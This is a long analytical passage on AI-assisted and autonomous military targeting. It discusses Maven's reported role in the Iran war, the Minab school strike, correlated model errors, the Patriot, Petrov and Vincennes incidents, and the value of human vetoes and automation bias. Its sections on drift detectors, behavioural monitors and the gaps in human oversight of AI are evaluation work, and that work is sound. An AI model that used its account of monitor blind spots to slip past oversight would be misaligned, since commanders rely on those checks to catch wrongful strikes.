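*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps staff plan attacks. According to The Decoder, the system included Anthropic's Claude model, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

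This does not establish that AI chose the school. Investigators considered the possibility, and officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. But these were early judgments from anonymous sources, and the public has not seen the investigation, so the question is still open.

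AI could have contributed to the strike on the school in Minab without choosing the target. Staff reviewing 1,000 proposed targets have less time to check each one against a recent photograph than staff reviewing 50. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as their programmers intended, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. If that happened in Minab, better target recognition would not have helped.

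Opponents and defenders of autonomous weapons can both find support in the case. A machine that relied on the old database entry would have attacked the school, however well it had done in trials. This was a change in meaning, since the same building had become a school. But people had final authority over the strike, and they had access to warnings and current satellite images. A machine that compared the entry with those images might have detected the sports field, and one that rejected old data would have stopped the attack.

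### Expiry dates, abstention and monitoring

The most direct remedy for Minab would be an expiry date on target data. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) says targeting platforms of this kind can already flag the age of data and prompt users to check newer images. Since commanders reportedly bypassed such warnings, the software would have to block an expired target until somebody verified it again. However, The Decoder reports that some of the target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, so a strict limit could have removed many real targets from the list. The army could still check the most important targets before a war begins, and an automatic comparison with public maps could pick out sites such as the school for an analyst to examine.

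Other remedies use a detector that compares each new image with the ones the system learned from and raises an alarm if it is too different, so that the weapon holds fire or refers the decision to a person. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that many earlier detectors worked only with a particular model, needed examples of the change they were supposed to detect, or required a lot of computing power. Its method uses large general-purpose vision models to detect new conditions, such as unusual weather, and new kinds of objects. A weapon could use a similar method to recognize heavy snow, but it would not help with the shepherds who carry rifles, because images of them look just like images of fighters.

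A weapon could also be set to hold fire when its confidence is low, but a change in conditions can make its confidence wrong too. Livingstone describes a US Air Force targeting program from 2021 whose confidence was about 90 percent but whose accuracy was only about 25 percent. A rule to hold fire below 80 percent confidence would have let most of those mistakes through. The threshold has to be tested in the new conditions, which again requires ground truth.

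Monitoring a system in use faces the same difficulty. *WATCH* (2025) presents a method that adjusts for a change in the inputs and then tests whether the relation between inputs and outcomes still holds. An extreme result is evidence that this relation has changed or that the adjustment was poor. The method requires outcome data, so it suits hospitals better than armies. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for requiring such tests in medicine.

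Armies could instead monitor how the system behaves. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes running a system many times to establish how much its behavior normally varies, then raising an alarm if its behavior falls outside that range. It cites a 2025 study by Shukla in which such monitors detected four kinds of anomaly faster than fixed thresholds did. But it warns that good overall results can hide severe instability in particular situations. A system that keeps attacking buildings from an old list may also be stable, so this kind of monitor would not have protected the school.

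An army that used all of these methods would catch many changes in inputs and some stale data. It would still be vulnerable to changes in what the inputs mean and to a clever enemy, unless soldiers or investigators on the ground kept checking who the targets really were.

### Is ground combat different?

Some people think the problem has no technical solution in close combat. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was approaching. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

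Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he would not let it decide. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. On a city street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers must infer which from context and behavior. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others expect more data and computing power to close such gaps. Ramos replies that "AI computes; it does not judge," and that the limit is structural.

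His own story raises a problem for this conclusion, because an experienced officer with well-trained soldiers, air support and several agreeing sources still made the wrong judgment in the conditions he describes. Whether the child by the road is playing or planting a bomb is also partly a question of fact, and a model could in principle learn to tell the difference from enough checked examples. Any objection that the attack would be unjustified is a moral one and applies equally in open country.

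His argument is stronger in a more modest form: trial results are less likely to hold in ground combat than over the open ocean, because ground combat is varied and full of deception. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) raises a similar concern about extending autonomous targeting from air defense to cities. Engineers could trace the failures of older, programmed systems, but they cannot reliably predict how a trained model will behave outside the conditions it learned from. Neither argument requires a permanent limit on AI.

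The reply that people also fail in new conditions is correct, but what matters is how much worse each gets. Suppose the commander's system errs in 2 percent of familiar cases and 40 percent of unfamiliar ones, while her soldiers err in 5 and 15 percent. If $u$ is the share of unfamiliar cases, the system does better only when

$$0.02(1-u) + 0.40u < 0.05(1-u) + 0.15u$$

which means that $u$ must be below about 11 percent. These rates are invented, and the commander's trial cannot supply the real ones unless its organizers deliberately included bad weather, decoys and unfamiliar places and tested her soldiers on them too. Until she has those results, she has a reason to rely on the system where conditions match the trial, and to go back to running it silently alongside her soldiers when the season, the town or the enemy's methods change.

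## Rare, very large errors and errors that occur together

The commander may find that her district does resemble the trial, so that the system keeps its low error rate there. But an error rate counts every wrong strike as one error, whether it kills a farmer or starts a war. Premise 4 of the fewer-errors argument is about the harm. The *expected harm* of a campaign is the sum, over everything that could go wrong, of each error's probability $p_i$ times the harm $h_i$ it would do:

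$$H = \sum_i p_i h_i$$

Two weapons can have the same expected harm but a very different spread of outcomes. A weapon that wrongly kills 100 people in every campaign has the same average as one that wrongly kills nobody in 99 campaigns and 10,000 people in the hundredth. A *tail error* is a rare error whose harm is many times that of an ordinary one.

### Ten thousand strikes

Suppose an army carries out 10,000 strikes in a campaign, and each strike on the wrong target kills two people. Soldiers choose the wrong target in 3 percent of strikes, which comes to 300 errors and 600 deaths. A machine errs in 1 percent of strikes, which comes to 100 errors and 200 deaths.

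Now suppose every copy of the machine has the same hidden fault, such as mistaking ambulances for military trucks after a certain software update. The fault may never appear, but if it does, it causes 1,000 more wrong strikes and 2,000 more deaths before anyone stops it. If the chance of this happening in a campaign is $p$, the machine's expected toll is $200 + 2{,}000p$ deaths, which is more than the soldiers' 600 when $p$ is above 20 percent.

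That leaves the machine a wide margin, but the margin almost disappears if the fault could start a wider war that killed 40,000 people, because $200 + 40{,}000p$ exceeds 600 once $p$ exceeds 1 percent. A single mistaken strike might start such a war, so the machine's error rate would still be about 1 percent, and anyone who compared only error rates would still think the machine was three times as good.

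### What testing can rule out

If the fault has a chance $p$ of appearing in each campaign, and the campaigns are independent, the probability of $n$ campaigns without it is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this probability 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 30 campaigns without the fault, its chance of occurring in any one campaign could still be as high as 10 percent. Ruling out a chance above 1 percent takes about 300 fault-free campaigns, or three million strikes.

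The ordinary error rate is much easier to establish. If investigators check 1,000 strikes and find ten errors, the true rate is probably between 0.5 and 1.8 percent, well below the soldiers' 3 percent. After a tenth of one campaign, the army could therefore have good evidence that its machine makes fewer ordinary errors than the soldiers, but it would still know almost nothing about the fault.

The 10 percent figure from 30 clean campaigns is an upper bound on the chance of the fault, and engineers may have good reasons to think the actual chance is far lower. They can look for the fault directly by showing the machine thousands of ambulances. They can also simulate hundreds of campaigns, but a simulation contains only the situations its designers thought of. Each software update weakens the evidence from earlier versions.

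### Copies that fail alike

Suppose 100 soldiers look at the same ambulance, and each has a 1 percent chance of mistaking it for a military truck. On average, one of them makes the mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance that more than five make it is about one in 2,000. A hundred drones running the same model on the same image also average one mistake, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 make it.

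Even a slight correlation matters when there are many decisions. If $N$ decisions each have an error rate $e$, and the errors of any two have a correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

$$\sqrt{N e (1-e)\left[1 + (N-1)\rho\right]}$$

For the machine's 10,000 strikes and 1 percent error rate, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 10 if the correlation between errors, $\rho$, is zero and about 100 if $\rho$ is 0.01. The average is 100 errors in both cases, and a trial with a few dozen images could not detect the difference in spread.

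An army might try to avoid shared errors by giving its units different models. Research on civilian AI suggests that this helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

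Newer models also share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got the same legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91 percent.

Running one model twice is an even weaker check. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), vision models had to follow a path through an image and report a sequence of eight colors. When two runs of the same model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the model. *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) tested models on tasks such as finding the right place to click on a screen. A second run of GPT-6.1 caught 17 percent of the model's misses, while a different, cheaper model caught 61 percent but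 also raised more alarms.

A different model is therefore worth having as a check. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ both accept the same false claim:

$$e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

If two models are wrong 10 and 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.5 percent of the time. Using probes that read each model's verdict from its internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. With those correlations, both models would be wrong 2.9 and 2.2 percent of the time, respectively. Requiring two models to agree before a drone fires would thus prevent about half of the better model's errors, but would let through four to six times as many as if their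 errors were independent. None of these studies tested targeting systems, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that people exaggerate the danger of using one algorithm everywhere. In hiring, its main example, a flawed algorithm used by every firm changes who ends up without a job but not how many people do, because that depends on the number of jobs. This argument does not carry over to war, because the number of civilians a faulty weapon can kill is not fixed in advance.

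A shared model has some advantages in war. Suppose a civilian passes ten drones that all get the same view of him, and each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly attacking him. If the drones run one model, his total risk is 1 percent, but if they run ten independent models, it is almost 10 percent. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that problems are easier to find and correct with only one algorithm. An army could repair a whole fleet with one update, which is faster than retraining thousands of soldiers.

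### The Patriot shootdowns

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The Patriot is an air-defense system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorize each shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Late on March 22, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was descending toward its base, killing both men on board. The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar display showed the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

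The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes a chain of failures. The Patriot's computer used criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The Tornado's identification system had failed without the aircrew knowing. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air. The army had trained the Patriot crew to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

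Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone could check a target before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot since the 1970s, explains how this precaution failed. On April 2, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for the nonexistent target and found a US Navy F/A-18. The missile killed the pilot, Lt. Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

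The Patriot had performed well by the usual measure of a missile defense. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, reports that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and stopped at least eight. But coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights within reach of about 60 batteries, which gave the batteries millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. So a failure could be extremely unlikely on each occasion and still be likely during the war.

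The sky also contained almost no enemy aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of testing, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. Two errors among millions of observations is a tiny error rate, but Hawley points out that two of the Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft.

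The two shootdowns show that a system with an excellent record against its intended targets can keep killing the wrong people after its commanders have seen the danger and tried to limit it. The shootdowns had different triggers, so they don't show one fault repeating across many batteries. People also took part in both, so they are poor evidence of what a machine would do alone.

### Petrov's judgment

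The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced a false warning with far higher stakes. On September 26, 1983, he was in charge of the center near Moscow that received data from Oko, a satellite network that watched for American missile launches. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which relies mainly on a history by David Hoffman, describes how a satellite reported a launch from a base in Montana, then four more. Petrov had ten minutes to judge whether an attack was under way.

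He decided it was a false alarm. He had learned in briefings to expect a massive attack, so an attack with five missiles made little sense to him. Soviet ground radar showed no missiles. According to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the satellite technology. The Soviet military had put Oko into service the year before, although it was not fully ready. Investigators later found that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as missile launches.

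The five warnings came from one system with one fault, so they were weaker evidence than they may have seemed. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of being false, the chance that all five were false would be one in 100,000. If the same fault would produce all five, the chance would still be 10 percent. The radar was valuable because sunlight on clouds could not cause the same error in it.

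Accounts differ on how much depended on Petrov. NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States* says he decided not to report the warning to his superiors. Russia Matters says the alerts had already gone to the General Staff automatically, though the judgment was his to make. Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have launched missiles if he had confirmed the attack. The incident is also a single case, famous because he was right, so it does not show that officers usually recognize false alarms. A program would have reached the same answer if its designers had thought to require agreement between satellites and radar.

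The case does show how little testing could achieve when the stakes are this high. Russia Matters cites an estimate that a nuclear war would have killed roughly 100 million people on the first day. If the machine in the 10,000-strike example could cause such a war, a one in 250,000 chance of doing so per campaign would cancel its advantage. Ruling out a risk of that size by testing would take about 750,000 campaigns.

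### People have tails too

About three weeks before Petrov's decision, Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 civilians, according to RFE/RL. The Soviets said they had mistaken it for a military plane. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air-defense systems, examines the downing of three more airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and the role of the systems' human operators. Militaries still make such mistakes. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and that an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 on December 4.

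People also kill civilians deliberately. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, the retired US Air Force general Deptula argues, as Arkin did, that machines have no rage or desire for revenge. He expects the unintended deaths they cause to be few compared with the atrocities of soldiers and terrorists, but he offers no data.

Human errors are not independent either. In March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. The soldiers were under orders, had lost comrades to mines and booby traps, and were among other men doing the same. Even without orders or group pressure, people misjudge the same things. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people who classified distorted images made errors more like one another's than like those of almost any AI model.

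The 10,000-strike example should therefore give soldiers a tail as well. If $q$ is the chance that soldiers cause a disaster that kills $h$ people, and $p$ is the machine's chance of causing one, the machine keeps its advantage as long as

$$p - q < \frac{400}{h}$$

For the wider war that costs 40,000 lives, the machine does worse than the soldiers only if its chance of starting the war exceeds theirs, $q$, by more than one percentage point. This is a much easier standard to meet than a 1 percent limit on the machine's own chance. Historians can estimate $q$ very roughly from past wars, but no comparable record exists for large fleets of autonomous weapons.

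Soldiers given the same orders can behave differently. Some of the men at My Lai refused to shoot, and the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the troops and a group of villagers and got the villagers out. Identical machines given the same unlawful order would probably all refuse it or all carry it out. A reliable built-in refusal could therefore make a massacre impossible, but without one the machines could kill everyone they were ordered to kill.

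### Is it rational to be more afraid of disasters?

Suppose the shared fault has a 10 percent chance of appearing and soldiers have no comparable risk of causing so many deaths at once. The machine's expected toll is then 400 deaths, compared with 600 for the soldiers. But one campaign in ten would end with about 2,200 deaths, whereas the soldiers' toll would nearly always be between 530 and 670 if their errors were independent. A commander who preferred the soldiers would accept 200 more deaths on average to avoid a 10 percent chance of about 2,200.

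Adding a separate penalty for disasters to the estimate of expected harm is hard to defend if every death counts equally, since somebody killed in a disaster loses as much as somebody killed in an ordinary mistake. A disaster may also do harm beyond the deaths, by destroying a whole community or provoking retaliation. Those harms belong in the estimate of expected harm, so a separate penalty for them would count them twice.

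Some people may still think that 2,000 deaths at once are worse than 2,000 separate deaths. If the badness of a campaign grows with the square of its death toll, the machine loses its advantage when the chance of the fault exceeds about 7 percent, rather than 20 percent. The square is arbitrary, but the example shows that even someone strongly averse to risk could prefer a machine whose faults are rare enough.

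Caution is better justified when nobody knows how likely the fault is. An army can correct its estimate of an ordinary error rate as results come in, but it may not learn that its machine can start a war until the war has begun. A large margin of safety is reasonable against an irreversible disaster whose probability nobody can bound. Demanding the same margin for ordinary wrong strikes would be a mistake, because the delay would lead to deaths that a better machine could prevent.

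How much risk is acceptable also depends on the alternative. Hawley traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system designed to stop incoming nuclear missiles. A high risk of firing at the wrong object might be worth taking to save a city from a nuclear warhead, but it made much less sense over Iraq, where nearly every aircraft was friendly.

### Limiting the damage

An army can reduce the harm a fault would do without knowing how likely the fault is. Suppose it stops its machines after every 100 strikes until people have checked the results. If the first check always reveals the fault, the fault can cause at most 100 further wrong strikes and 200 deaths. Even if the fault were certain to appear, the machines' toll would be at most 400 deaths, still below the soldiers' 600. If the first check missed the fault and the second caught it, the toll could reach 600, the same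 as the soldiers'.

The cap has to apply to the whole fleet. If each of a hundred drones had its own allowance of 100 strikes, they could carry out all 10,000 before anyone checked. A fleet-wide cap reduces both the chance of a full-scale disaster and the expected number of deaths. Dividing the work between two different models is a weaker protection. If each model had its own fault, as likely to appear as a single model's fault but affecting half as many strikes, a full-scale disaster would become less likely but the expected number of deaths would not change.

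Other limits protect against different failures.

| Limit | What it restricts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Who is within reach, including another country's forces | Wrong maps or coordinates |
| Duration | How long a fault can continue and how far conditions can change | A fast weapon can do great harm in minutes |
| Number of strikes | Harm that builds up from one strike to the next | One strike may be enough to start a war |
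| Type of target | Which mistakes are possible | The machine misidentifies the type, or people are near a permitted target |

A limit on numbers would do little to prevent the wider war. Keeping the machines away from borders and forbidding attacks on another power's missile-warning radars would do more. Time limits can be enforced mechanically. Deptula quotes a 2018 US government submission to United Nations talks that lists self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms among the ways to reduce risks to civilians. Such a mechanism is most useful if it works independently of the model, so that one fault cannot disable both.

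The Patriot case shows that limiting a system's authority to fire can also prevent it from protecting people. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defense, without approval from its own controllers. Since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, Hawley writes that the decision effectively removed the Patriot from combat. The Patriot did not fire again in that campaign, and by luck there were no more ballistic missiles for it to stop. The Defense Science Board recommended narrower measures, including safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control by operators.

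The commander could limit her system to a few strikes between checks and confine it to an area far from any border. She would then need much less evidence about its rarest faults, but she would depend on people to find out whom it had hit and stop it in time.

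## Whether a human veto improves the result

The commander could have a soldier check each strike before the system carries it out. According to Premise 5 of the fewer-errors argument, no such arrangement does better than the system alone. The soldier can improve the result only by vetoing strikes that would be mistakes, though many people assume the check will help because two judges seem safer than one.

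### When an override helps

An *override* replaces the rule's answer with a person's. In a yes-or-no choice, every override either corrects an error or introduces one. If a person overrides a fraction $k$ of all cases and a share $q$ of those overrides are right, accuracy changes by

$$kq - k(1-q) = k(2q-1)$$

A human veto raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose a rule is right in 90 percent of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer overrides 100 of its answers and is right about 30 of them. He corrects 30 errors and introduces 70, so accuracy falls to 86 percent. He still has some skill, because overrides chosen at random would be right only 10 percent of the time. The better the rule, the harder it is to find cases where it is probably wrong.

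A veto on killing is different, because a correct one spares a civilian and a mistaken one only lets a fighter go. If a wrongful killing is $c$ times as bad as a missed fighter, the average benefit of a veto is $qc - (1-q)$, which is positive when

$$q > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

If $c$ is 9, vetoes are worth having as long as more than one in ten is right. The table shows a system that proposes 1,000 strikes, 50 of them on civilians, and a soldier who vetoes 100 of the 1,000, 20 of them correctly.

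| | No veto | With the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians attacked | 50 | 30 |
| Fighters let go by mistake | 0 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 95% | 89% |
| Harm, in missed fighters | 450 | 350 |

A study that measured only accuracy would conclude that this soldier made things worse.

Random vetoes would not help here, even with the low threshold for a useful veto, because they would be right only 5 percent of the time. In the commander's hypothetical district, where about 30 percent of the people the system marks are civilians, even random vetoes would reduce the harm, but only because the system should not be firing at most of the people it marks. She could get a better result by raising the system's threshold for firing. A soldier's veto is worth having if he recognizes bad strikes that a stricter threshold would still allow.

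### Experts who could overrule a rule

Researchers have often given experts a rule's answer and let them change it. Goldberg did this with his rule for telling neurosis from psychosis. The judges knew how accurate the rule was, and most of them became a little more accurate with its help, but every one would have done better by always following it. Leli and Filskov gave some clinicians their rule's answers, which were right 83 percent of the time. With this help, inexperienced clinicians were right 68 percent of the time and experienced ones 75 percent.

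*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a baseball version of Goldberg's experiment. Participants had to say which of two players had won an award, and they learned that the player from the higher-placed team had won 70 percent of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups did worse than the rule alone would have. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried such experiments in only a few settings.

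*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of tools that prisons and courts use to predict whether offenders will commit new crimes. It scores the tools by the chance that they rank a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among offenders whose risk level an assessor had changed, the score fell from 0.67 before the change to 0.59 after it, which removed almost half of the tools' advantage over guessing.

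Part of that loss may be an illusion. When an assessor moves an offender to a higher risk level, the offender usually gets closer supervision, and if that supervision works, the assessor's prediction will look wrong. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) found that when parole officers in Georgia chose stricter supervision than an algorithm recommended, fewer parolees were arrested again. When officers chose lighter supervision, arrests did not change significantly. The stricter overrides may have worked because supervision reduces crime, whether or not the officers had picked the right people.

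Bail decisions provide a cleaner test. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large American city who saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant. The judges had to predict only whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

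A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release more people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, which let the researchers estimate how the people kept in jail would have behaved if released. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent chose their overrides no better than chance.

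The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as their colleagues and used the recorded facts in much the same way, but they seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or drug use. The weaker judges paid more attention to race, and they released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Some people can evidently recognize the unusual facts that justify overriding a formula, as in Meehl's broken-leg example, but an army that chose its reviewers by seniority would probably not find those people.

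These studies don't refute the case for a veto on killing, because they either treated mistakes in both directions as equally bad or held the number of releases fixed. But if a soldier chose what to veto no better than chance, a stricter threshold would work better.

### Teams of people and AI

Modern AI gives people explanations and confidence levels as well as a score. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), pools 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

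The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people had to spot fake hotel reviews or identify birds, with help from an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on both tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. The commander's soldiers are like the people judging hotel reviews, since her system was more accurate than they were in the trial. Showing the soldiers its answers would probably make them more accurate than they are now, but less accurate than the system.

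Human–AI teams may do worse than the better partner alone because people rarely learn whether their answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the same experiments and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. When people got explanations from the AI but no such feedback, teams did clearly worse than the better partner. When people got both, teams tended to do better, though the data are also consistent with no gain. No experiment in the collection deliberately varied feedback, so something else may explain the difference. Even if feedback does help, soldiers will rarely get enough of it in war.

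Stronger AI also leaves people fewer errors to correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions. Combining human and AI answers raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 percent. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions to send to people, since it was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On questions where its confidence was low, people with AI help were slightly more accurate than the AI alone, but mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions.

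Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected more than 35,000 judgments from 416 people on tasks related to overseeing AI. With the AI's help, people corrected its errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. This is a serious problem for a veto over strikes, because a reviewer can improve the result only by catching the machine's errors.

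### Why reviewers approve mistakes

*Automation bias* is the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. They were about 80 percent accurate when the suggestion was right and 20 to 45 percent accurate when it was wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The paper also cites an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

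The recruiters' behavior is understandable, since careful checking rarely finds an error when the machine is nearly always right. It also means that improving the system can make reviewers less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

In 2024, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a security setting by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance leveled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so the experiment is better evidence about the value of training than about how often officers would rely too much on AI.

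Time pressure makes careful checking harder still. Officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions. At that rate, one person could approve the 1,000 targets of the Iran war's first day in less than six hours. Spending half an hour on each target would take 500 hours, which is an eight-hour shift for 63 officers. A commander who buys a targeting system for its speed has a strong reason not to assign that many officers to checking.

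A hurried reviewer's vetoes can be right as often as a careful reviewer's and still prevent much less harm. In the example of 1,000 strikes, the careful soldier vetoed 100 and was right about 20. A hurried one might veto ten and be right about two. Both are right about one veto in five, but the careful soldier reduces the harm from 450 to 350, while the hurried one reduces it only to 440. An army therefore has to measure how many of the bad strikes its reviewers catch, as well as how often their vetoes are right.

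A recommendation can also change how much a person risks by disagreeing with it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed how much judges risk by making certain decisions. A judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can point to that advice if things go wrong, but a soldier who vetoes a strike against the machine's advice has no such protection if the man he spares later kills someone.

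On September 16, 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses from human rights groups, policy institutes and a university. They offered expert opinion rather than new measurements, but the experiments support their warning.

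Two days later, CNN reported a near miss that *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) treats as an example of automation bias. During the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons program. Military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake. The public does not know how the analyst used the AI or who caught the error, so the case could be evidence for or against human checking. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always hidden their uncertainty and AI makes it easier for them to feel confident.

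### The Vincennes

People can also make mistakes by disbelieving a machine that is right. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air airliner took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. Its recordings showed the plane climbing steadily along a commercial air route and sending a civilian identification code. But a crew member had linked the plane to a military code, and others told the captain that it was descending toward the ship. The investigators thought that stress had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. Once the crew believed an Iranian F-14 was attacking, they took new information as confirmation.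 The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had concluded that the same plane was not a threat.

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 trusted a wrong classification, whereas the Vincennes crew misread correct data. The ship's Aegis system recorded the plane's height and course accurately, but this does not mean it should have made the decision by itself, because the data did not establish who was flying the plane or why. A much simpler safeguard might have helped, in which the software compared the crew's report of a descent with its own altitude data and blocked the launch until somebody explained the difference.

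### What a reviewer needs

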